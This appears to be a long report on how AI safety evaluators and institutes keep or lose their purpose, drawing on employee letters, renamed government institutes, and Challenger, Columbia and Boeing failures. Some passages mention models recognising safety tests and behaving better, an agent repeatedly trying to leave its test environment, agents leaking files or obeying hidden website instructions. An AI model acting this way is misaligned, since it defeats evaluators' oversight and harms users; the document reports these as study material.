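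Some of this has improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Early studies mostly described volunteers who improvised, while studies since 2023 increasingly describe specialised jobs and regular procedures. One of the studies interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

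Support from employers has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and a similar number found that even the staff assigned to it often lacked expertise or training. Some people applied every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them all. Responsible-AI teams were often badly understaffed, and jobs in design and policy were especially insecure. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. This encourages better records, but it isn't a professional norm, because the company can drop the target.

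Resistance from other staff can be a bigger obstacle than poor tools. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings at one technology organisation in 2023, intending to improve its checklists and audits. The more pressing problem, they found, was that many practitioners saw little reason to use these tools.

These studies are weak evidence about the largest AI developers' safety teams. Most rely on interviews, and people in any department may say they need more staff. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. People who test for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI or Anthropic are also likely to have better pay and more prestige than people who check hiring programs for bias. But they too may face launch deadlines and frequent reorganisation.

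### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

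The statement is good evidence that many people in rival companies share a worry and will say so together. It is weaker evidence of a norm that would make them defy an employer, because employees who signed were agreeing with their employers, at least in public. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company also helped shape the wording.

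Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous on the first day, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The anonymous signatories may have feared their managers, or just wanted to avoid attention online.

The signatories were also a small share of the workforce, and that share varied by company. Zvi relays an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. People who didn't sign may have disagreed or not heard about the statement in time. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, so we can't infer from it what evaluators in particular believe they owe the public.

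A letter from June 2024 had asked more of the companies themselves, calling for an end to agreements that stop staff from criticising their employer over risks. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. The difference between 13 and 1,324 signatories is partly due to two years of growing concern, but probably also to the greater risk of signing a letter that your employer dislikes.

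Staff can also use a letter to defend an employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Several people known for their concern about safety, including Jan Leike, appear not to have signed. Many employees were about to sell shares, and his dismissal had put the sale at risk, so we can't tell how many signed out of loyalty and how many to protect their money.

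### Resignations and dismissals

A resignation is usually more informative than a signature because the person gives up more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

Two of Anthropic's safety leads then agreed with much of what Coxon had said but did not resign. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

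Posts by Anthropic's safety staff suggest that they can be candid about the danger, but their norm is far from an engineer's. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would have a duty to refuse to approve it, even if a worse engineer might approve it instead. Many AI researchers believe that a careful company should keep developing AI because a less careful one might otherwise take its place. They can believe this sincerely, but the resulting shared norm is to warn people and keep working.

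Staff objections have sometimes changed what a company does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Protest achieved less in 2026, when Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative to another Pentagon deal. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he resigned because the deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

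Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies listen because they fear losing skilled staff and failing to hire more. This is plausible, but resignations can also weaken the norm inside the company. Suppose four of a team's ten evaluators would refuse to soften a finding. If all four resign in protest and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in four would refuse, the team goes from four such people to one.

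People who resign publicly are also unusual, since most people who leave don't explain why, and those who stay may have objected privately and won. Unless we know how many left without explanation and how many won privately, we can't use a list of resignations to compare companies' safety norms.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how uncertain an unwritten norm can be. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they acted "within the working norms of the time". One of them, Mikita Balesni, had shared a proposal on keeping AI models' reasoning readable with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Hindustan Times reports that Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets first. Tomek Korbak considered disappearing messages ordinary security practice, but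 OpenAI said it had not approved the app they used.

Whoever is right, a written rule on what safety staff may tell outside evaluators, and how, would have made it easier to show whether anyone broke it. Korbak has since called for companies to write such rules. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but that assurance may not make them less afraid.

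### Moving between companies and government

Few people can test advanced models, so the same people tend to work at several organisations. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include two former White House advisers on AI. Ben Buchanan, who served under President Biden, signed as a consultant to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served under President Trump, signed as an OpenAI employee.

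The movement of staff between companies and government spreads skill quickly. An evaluator who comes to UK AISI from OpenAI knows which safeguards tend to fail and which questions a company would rather not answer. If she later returns to a company, she can explain what government testers need. She also has a reputation to protect in the wider network, not just with her current employer.

She also brings her old employer's assumptions. She may have learned at OpenAI to ask whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's framework, and she may keep asking that at AISI without considering whether the threshold is in the right place. Her new colleagues are unlikely to object if most of them learned the job in the same few companies. AISI could reduce this risk by also hiring people from fields such as nuclear safety or epidemiology, although they would need time to learn how AI models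 work.

If she hopes to return to a company for much higher pay, she may also avoid making enemies there, which is one way capture can begin. The auditors' rule would keep her from testing her own past work for a year. Extending it to everything her former employer makes would remove more of the conflict, but it would also keep some of AISI's best-informed people off the tests where they are most useful.

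### What evaluators owe their employers

Evaluators at UK AISI are civil servants, so they have duties that company evaluators don't. Britain's Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010, forbids them to mislead ministers or Parliament, or to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. An evaluator who thinks her manager wants her to break the code can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. In the United States, a criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a CAISI evaluator can't normally test a model from a company whose shares she owns.

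The Civil Service Code does not give a civil servant the right to tell the public about a danger she finds. If she learns that a model can break into hospital networks, she must make sure that the minister knows. If he decides to do nothing, she must accept his decision and keep official information confidential.

A company evaluator may have much more money at stake. Suppose the company has granted her shares worth $2 million, half of which she will receive only if she stays two more years. She loses $40,000 if a delayed launch cuts the share price by 2%, but $1 million if she is dismissed for insisting on the delay. The shares discourage her from objecting mainly because she could lose her job, so protection against dismissal would help even if she still held all the shares.

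Confidentiality terms can keep safety staff quiet after they leave a company. Some terms protect technical information, such as a model's design, while others bar criticism of the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and threatened in its documents that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former staff from the promise.

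Civil servants' duties under their code are part of their terms of employment. AI companies could similarly write an outside code into evaluators' contracts, along with a promise not to punish anyone for following it. A manager who asked an evaluator to soften a finding would then be asking them to break the company's own contract. The company could leave the promise out of later contracts, but applicants would notice and could ask why.

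## Shared understanding of what the job is

An outside code can require an evaluator to report what she finds, but what she should look for depends on assumptions she shares with her colleagues, ministers and the companies. Scott called these assumptions the cultural-cognitive pillar. The pillar is strongest when people can't picture the field without a particular body. Investors may complain about auditors, but few can imagine a stock market without them. An AI institute would be as secure as auditors are if companies booked its tests as automatically as they consult their lawyers, and if a minister who wanted to close it first had to explain who would do the testing instead.

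### Three kinds of legitimacy

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three reasons people accept an organisation. It has pragmatic legitimacy if it serves their interests, moral legitimacy if they think it does the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy if it makes sense to them or they take it for granted.

OpenAI's support for the American testing center looks at least partly pragmatic. The company has asked for more money and support for the center, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press story. Government testers look for flaws in OpenAI's models at no charge, so it has good reason to want more of them. OpenAI's support could fade if a private firm offered faster tests, or if the center published a finding that drove customers away from OpenAI.

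PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The request called the center's moral legitimacy into question. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists responded by stressing the need for nonpartisan experts. Her objection concerned whether the center was doing its job properly, and a bigger budget wouldn't resolve it.

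No AI body has much cognitive legitimacy yet, but the idea of an AI institute may have some. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and within a year five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies. Araujo and colleagues call the institute perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments have adopted in much the same form. Its spread suggests that officials find the idea easy to understand, but not that they would miss any particular institute if it closed.

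People may now take some safety practices more for granted than the organizations behind them. Dozens of British politicians were among those who complained after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. They had come to expect every major model to come with a report, no matter who wrote the report.

Suchman thought cognitive legitimacy was the hardest kind to create and the most durable once it existed. Someone who takes an institute for granted never asks whether it should exist, even if its free tests get worse, while someone who supports it for those tests will reconsider.

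### What "safety" covers

Governments founded the first AI safety institutes without agreeing on what "safety" meant. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that linked "particular safety risks" to the most capable models. These risks included deliberate misuse and loss of control, and the signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they also wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which could cover almost anything.

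Different groups want different things from a safety institute, and one with a few dozen evaluators can't do all of them well. People who worry about catastrophes want evaluators to find out whether a model could help start an epidemic or escape its developers' control. Others care more about everyday harm, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women or a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager lonelier. Defence officials want to know what a hostile state could do with a model, and whether a Chinese model is safe to use in government.

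Araujo and colleagues argue for concentrating on the most advanced models because these change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up, while regulators of hospitals or banks already understand the harms in their own fields. Iyer reports that some critics say this neglects other harms, while others think a focus on safety holds back innovation. The division of labour also depends on other regulators doing their part, and it isn't clear which of them should check a general chatbot that millions of people ask about their health.

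The vagueness of "safety" helped the institutes win support. In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg described this effect as strategic ambiguity. Leaders choose words that people with different aims can each interpret in their own way, which lets those people act together without settling their differences.

Suppose 100 legislators are voting on whether to create a Model Testing Office. Thirty care about catastrophes, thirty about everyday harm and thirty about national security, and ten oppose the Office. A bill covering only one danger gets 30 votes, but a bill for "AI safety" gets 90. Five years later, a minister tells the Office to work only on national security. Sixty of its original supporters object, but he doesn't need their votes because national security tests also count as "AI safety". If the statute had listed all three kinds of test, he would have needed 51 votes to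 remove the other two, and could have counted on only about 40.

A vague mandate does let evaluators investigate a new danger without waiting for a new law. Few legislators in 2023, for example, would have listed emotional dependence on chatbots among the things an institute should study.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Safety normally includes protection from accidents, while security usually means protection from hostile people. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but he also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

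Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the American institute's stated tasks more when he renamed it CAISI that June. The center would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would focus on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and compare American models with foreign ones. It would also oppose foreign rules that it considered needlessly burdensome to American companies.

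The table compares the two bodies' published tasks and work. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the British institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose before | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Advance the science and practice of AI safety |
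| Purpose after | Understand serious risks to security | Support industry and assess risks to national security |
| Work that continued | Tests of biological knowledge, hacking, safeguards and loss of control | Tests of hacking and safeguards, and agreements with companies |
| Work dropped or reduced | Bias | Work on "safety" as a general goal |
| Work added | Criminal misuse, and a fund for alignment research | Comparisons with Chinese models, and opposition to foreign rules |

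The change in Britain was real but fairly narrow. In early 2024 the institute had tested whether a model gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds, a test that would be hard to justify under Kyle's new description. But its research agenda of May 2025 still covered loss of control and AI's influence on people. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister to warn about AI systems that build their own successors, a danger that can arise without a hostile attacker.

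CAISI's output changed more. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. CAISI's best-known publication of 2025, a study of DeepSeek, found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions. That is a useful safety result, but the center also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick presented the study as proof of American dominance.

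### Loss of purpose or adaptation

Some see the new names as a loss of purpose. An institute's name influences who applies to work there and what ministers think to ask it. If researchers who study bias stop applying to a "security" institute, it will eventually have nobody who can test for bias, even if a later minister wants that work to resume. The American center is also tasked with opposing foreign rules, which puts it on the industry's side in disputes where it might have given neutral evidence.

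The other view is that the new names allowed the work to continue. Boin and colleagues count it as a strength when an institution changes its practices to protect its core. The second Trump administration was hostile to AI safety as a cause, but it accepted much of the same testing when it was described as security work. In June 2026 it asked for early access to powerful models because they "introduce new national security considerations", in the words of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

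We can't know whether either government would have closed its institute under the old name. In Britain, the adaptation view fits the evidence better because the institute kept most of its research and received more funding. The view also fits CAISI's first year reasonably well, but the center has since stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't compare its newer tests with earlier ones.

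One sign suggests that the older concern survived, even though the center's name no longer included "safety". On 16 October 2026 the center, by then called CAISSI, published guidance with two security agencies on AI agents that depart from their instructions when nobody has attacked them, which is a safety problem in the original sense.

### "Super Intelligence"

The third change of vocabulary came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, he had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also came when the public was hostile to AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a poll in which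 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

The order did not change any agency's tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office took a new name in November but kept its existing programmes. NIST updated its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order, and the page still links to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under the old title.

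The new term could still make it harder to discuss danger. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. Under the order, it means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes some simple programs. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. If an evaluator at CAISSI now warns that a company is close to building superintelligence, an official may dismiss the warning because, by the order's definition, the government has been buying superintelligence for years.

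The legal meaning may change too. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress can adopt one, and a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover. The law firm also notes that Trump posted in October that the White House regards people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". If the term becomes a sign of loyalty to one president, the next may want to drop it. CAISSI would then probably need a fourth name, and people can hardly take a body for granted if its name keeps changing.

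### How companies use the word

Inside AI companies, "safety" covers even more. It can mean stopping a chatbot from writing abuse, protecting teenage users, or controlling a future system that is smarter than its makers. If a company moves ten evaluators from testing its models for biological weapons risks to product work, then hires twenty people to improve its content filters, it can truthfully say it has ten more safety staff, even though fewer people now test for biological weapons risks.

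Managers can also move a danger out of the strictest category without denying that it matters. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its rules for users. This may have been sensible, but a highly persuasive model no longer triggered the framework's safeguards. The "AI Safety Levels" in Anthropic's first framework likewise reflected catastrophic dangers, so a chatbot that flattered vulnerable people could have received a low level.

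The White House Accord also uses "safety" in a narrow sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to adopt "safety policies" and lists the areas as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models gaining unintended access to other systems. A company could comply with the Accord without checking whether its chatbot harms teenagers.

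Outsiders can't easily correct for these differences because companies base their safety claims on evaluations done by themselves or by vendors they choose, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. A company therefore decides both how to test its model and which dangers to test for.

### Tools that outlast their makers

A shared understanding is harder to change once people build it into their everyday tools. The reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked 2023 order was 10²⁶ computing operations, and California adopted the same number in SB 53. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is lower, at 10²⁵. Lawyers and engineers in many companies now plan around these numbers, even though a compute threshold may be a poor measure of danger.

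Incident categories can spread in a similar way. The October guidance from CAISSI and its partners defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. For example, it would be a control incident if an agent booking a flight sent private files to a stranger on its own initiative. If hidden text on a website tricked the agent into sending them, it would not primarily be a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. The guidance also defines near-misses, and neither definition requires anyone to be hurt.

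The guidance is voluntary, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the guidance's definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If an insurer asks a company how many control incidents it had last year, the company will have to count them, even if CAISSI has closed by then.

Software can spread a method more quickly than a document can. UK AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. An evaluator gives it tasks, a procedure for the model to follow in attempting them, and a rule for scoring its answers. Another evaluator can then run the same test on a different model, or change one part and see how the result changes. METR moved its best-known tests from its own software to Inspect in January 2026. The licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, so evaluators elsewhere could keep using Inspect if a minister closed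 AISI. Someone would still have to pay to maintain it.

The international network of AI institutes tries to agree on methods. Ten countries and the EU announced the plan for the network in Seoul in May 2024, hoping to share what they learned about models and to monitor incidents. Governments also agreed there to work out which risks they would consider intolerable. According to the OECD article, the institutes could help set the thresholds for those risks.

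In the network's first joint test that November, evaluators from several countries examined one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. If a British evaluator scores a model at 70% and a Singaporean scores it at 55%, they need to know whether they used the same instructions before they can conclude anything about the model. Once they agree on the instructions and write them down, their successors can use them even if one of the institutes closes.

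In December 2025, the network dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on which dangers matter most. But agreeing on a method doesn't oblige them to test for dangers their own governments would rather not discuss.

The owner of a tool can also change it. Iyer reports that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on NIST's Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Even if NIST removes them, Japanese officials can keep what they took from the earlier version.

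## How a body can survive and lose its purpose

Evaluators can preserve a method after their institute closes, but they can also keep using one that no longer protects anyone. An institute where this happens still has a name, a budget and a full calendar of tests. Sociologists and accident investigators have described several ways organisations reach this state, mostly in industries older than AI. In most of their cases, nobody decided to abandon the organisation's purpose.

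### What integrity means for an organisation

An organisation has integrity when its purpose, words and actions agree, even under pressure. In *The Moral Commonwealth* (1992), Philip Selznick treated integrity as fidelity to an organisation's defining principles. He also warned there, as Besharov and Khurana note, that what keeps an organisation running may not serve its ideals. An AI institute, for example, keeps running partly by staying agreeable to the companies that lend it models. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), a reprinted talk about his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Selznick again stressed the danger of separating an organisation's means from its moral ends.

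In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), the Harvard business professor Lynn Sharp Paine contrasted integrity with compliance. A company that aims at compliance tries to stop its staff from breaking the law, mainly through rules, training and penalties. One that aims at integrity also builds its values into everyday decisions. One of Paine's cases was Sears, whose American car repair shops were accused in 1992 of selling customers repairs they didn't need. Nobody had told the staff to cheat, but managers had set quotas for particular repairs and paid commission on sales. An AI company could likewise file every safety report on time while paying its product managers for launching early.

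*An ‘Institution-First’ Conception of Public Integrity* (Kirby, 2021) defines the integrity of a public institution as a robust disposition to pursue its purpose efficiently, within the limits of its legitimate powers and consistently with its commitments. The definition requires an institution to pursue its purpose but not to achieve it, because some purposes can't be achieved. For example, evaluators can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so an institute doesn't lose its integrity by failing to prove this, but it does if it stops looking properly for such abilities.

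These writers disagree about who may change the purpose. Selznick tied integrity to an organisation's "distinctive competence", meaning what it does especially well. Kirby objects that this makes it hard to explain how an institution could change its purpose and keep its integrity. He accepts a change if the institution follows the proper procedure and keeps its promises to others. Ceva and Ferretti, in *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption*, go further and hold that an institution's officials must keep revising its purpose. When British ministers told the AI Security Institute not to work on bias, they may have weakened something it did well, which would have worried Selznick. Kirby would mainly ask whether ministers had the right to decide this and whether the institute had promised anyone otherwise.

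Paine's approach lets a company choose its own values, so a company that openly put speed ahead of caution could in principle satisfy it. This is too lenient for an internal safety team, whose work protects people who had no say in those values.

Kirby thinks that, with rare exceptions, a public body should keep its promises to others even when they conflict with its purpose, as long as keeping them is within its powers. This is awkward for institutes that depend on agreements with companies. Suppose an institute promises a company that it will publish nothing about a model for 90 days, and in the second week its evaluators find that the model can break into hospital networks. Publishing would serve the institute's purpose, but on Kirby's view it should normally keep its promise. The institute's mistake was to make such a broad promise without reserving the right to warn the hospitals.

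### Decoupling

Decoupling means keeping a formal structure for show while doing the real work without regard to it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt structures, such as a hospital's ethics committee or a company's planning department, because society expects them to. The structure brings legitimacy and money, and improves the organisation's chances of survival, whether or not it helps with the work.

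A safety body starts to lose its purpose when it gets in the way of the company's work. If an AI company's safety review board applied its rules strictly, it might hold up a launch that the company needs. But if the company abolished the board, it would lose the trust of customers and regulators. The easiest course is to keep the board and decide on the launch at another meeting. The board's members still review documents, and nobody checks what difference they make, because a check would embarrass everyone involved.

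James Westphal and Edward Zajac found something similar in large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s. Many announced pay plans that tied their chief executive's rewards to long-term results, then made little or no use of them. But decoupling isn't always permanent. A safety officer hired for appearances may, over a few years, recruit allies and come to expect people to answer her questions.

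Staff can also follow a policy faithfully without serving its goal, which Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called means–ends decoupling in 2012. This may be the greater danger for AI evaluators, who can run every required test and still learn little about what a model will do after release. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests as tests nearly 80% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even an honest evaluator may get a reassuring result that is worthless as evidence of safety.

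### Co-optation

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. He distinguished between sharing real power and sharing only the appearance of it. Sharing real power can change an organisation's purpose a great deal, whereas an advisory panel that nobody listens to does little to change it.

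The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began with powerful enemies, including private electricity companies. To win local support, it gave control of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. The TVA's agricultural staff came to share their allies' views. They opposed other federal agencies that the Farm Bureau disliked, such as one that helped poor farmers, and they resisted the TVA's policy of buying a protective strip of public land around its reservoirs.

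The bargain gave the TVA time to develop its electricity business, as Besharov and Khurana point out, so its leaders might reasonably have agreed to it even if they had foreseen the drawbacks. But they treated the choice of partners as an administrative detail, and by the time they could see its effect on policy, the partners were too useful to risk offending.

An AI institute could also lose its purpose if it let company engineers help choose its tests. The engineers know the models well and would improve many of the tests. But they might also find technical reasons to drop a biology test that had embarrassed their employer, and the institute's staff might agree because they needed the engineers' help with the next model.

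### Capture and how to prove it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss wrote that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Under this definition, someone who alleges capture has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this and could plausibly have caused it. People often use the term more loosely, alleging capture whenever a regulator makes a decision that an industry likes.

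An institute might stop testing whether chatbots can manipulate users a month after a company complains about the test. To prove capture, a critic would first need to show that the test protected the public. If the test gave a different result every time, the institute was right to drop it. The critic would also need evidence that the complaint influenced the decision, such as emails or staff testimony. Even then, one dropped test would be weak evidence of capture, because the definition requires a pattern.

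Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry's influence makes regulation less useful but the public still benefits from it. Most real cases are probably weak capture. Closing a weakly captured institute would leave the public with even less protection.

### Normalisation of deviance

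An organisation can also lose its purpose without outside pressure, as its staff get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

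The joints' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed them. After a flight in November 1981, engineers found such damage. They ran tests, calculated how much damage a ring could take, and concluded that there was still a safety margin and that a second ring would serve as a backup. They found more damage on later flights, but each shuttle came home, which seemed to confirm their calculation, and they came to expect and record damage that had at first surprised them.

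On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan argued that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. By then, under the rules and past decisions, damaged rings counted as an acceptable risk. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had opposed the launch, blamed the managers much more. Even if he was right about that evening, Vaughan's account explains why his evidence looked weak to people who had accepted similar damage for four years.

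AI evaluators could follow the same steps. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment. The first time, the staff investigate for a week and decide that it misread an instruction. The tenth time, they spend an hour on it, and by the fiftieth, they just add a line to a spreadsheet.

### How Boeing staff certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017.

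The FAA had strong formal powers. No airline could fly the MAX without its approval, and it could demand any document from Boeing. But it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because it could never hire enough specialists to do it all. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

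The system failed partly because the FAA lacked information. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were still thinking of the earlier, weaker version when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

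In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A U.S. House committee published the results in 2020 and also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In one case, the specialists thought debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came four months later.

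It is unclear whether this case counts as capture. Congress had pressed the FAA in 2012 to delegate more, as manufacturers wanted, which fits the definition. But a company can deceive a regulator without having captured it, and the rudder decision could reflect an honest engineering disagreement. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle. It probably is, as long as the regulator can tell when a delegate has stayed silent.

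In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve Boeing's choice of delegates, gave the delegates the right to speak to the FAA directly, and created fines for managers who interfered with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that the delegates were better protected than before, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

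### Why NASA's safety staff stayed silent

About 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return 16 days later, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters after the *Challenger* accident. It also had safety staff at each space centre and sent safety representatives to each flight's management meetings. Its specifications did not allow the fuel tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. But the tank had shed foam on most of the flights NASA had good pictures of, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers let the next flights go ahead.

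During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers who were worried about the wing tried three times to get pictures of it from military satellites or telescopes, but managers turned them down. Without the pictures, the engineers could not show whether the foam had done serious damage. NASA was thus asking them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when a safety rule should require proof that it is safe. The investigators later judged that a rescue with another shuttle might have been feasible if NASA had understood the damage in the first few days.

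The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety representatives had attended the relevant meetings but had not raised questions independently. The Board thought this was mostly because the shuttle programme paid for the safety work and the safety staff could not do detailed analyses of their own. They could therefore only approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who knew more than they did. The headquarters safety office was more independent, but it had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

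The Board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement. NASA adopted a version of this, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing another crew before it retired in 2011. This record is only weak evidence that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 flights safely without any reform.

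A safety team at an AI company is in a similar position if it depends on the developers for its computing power.

### Whether splitting promotion from oversight works

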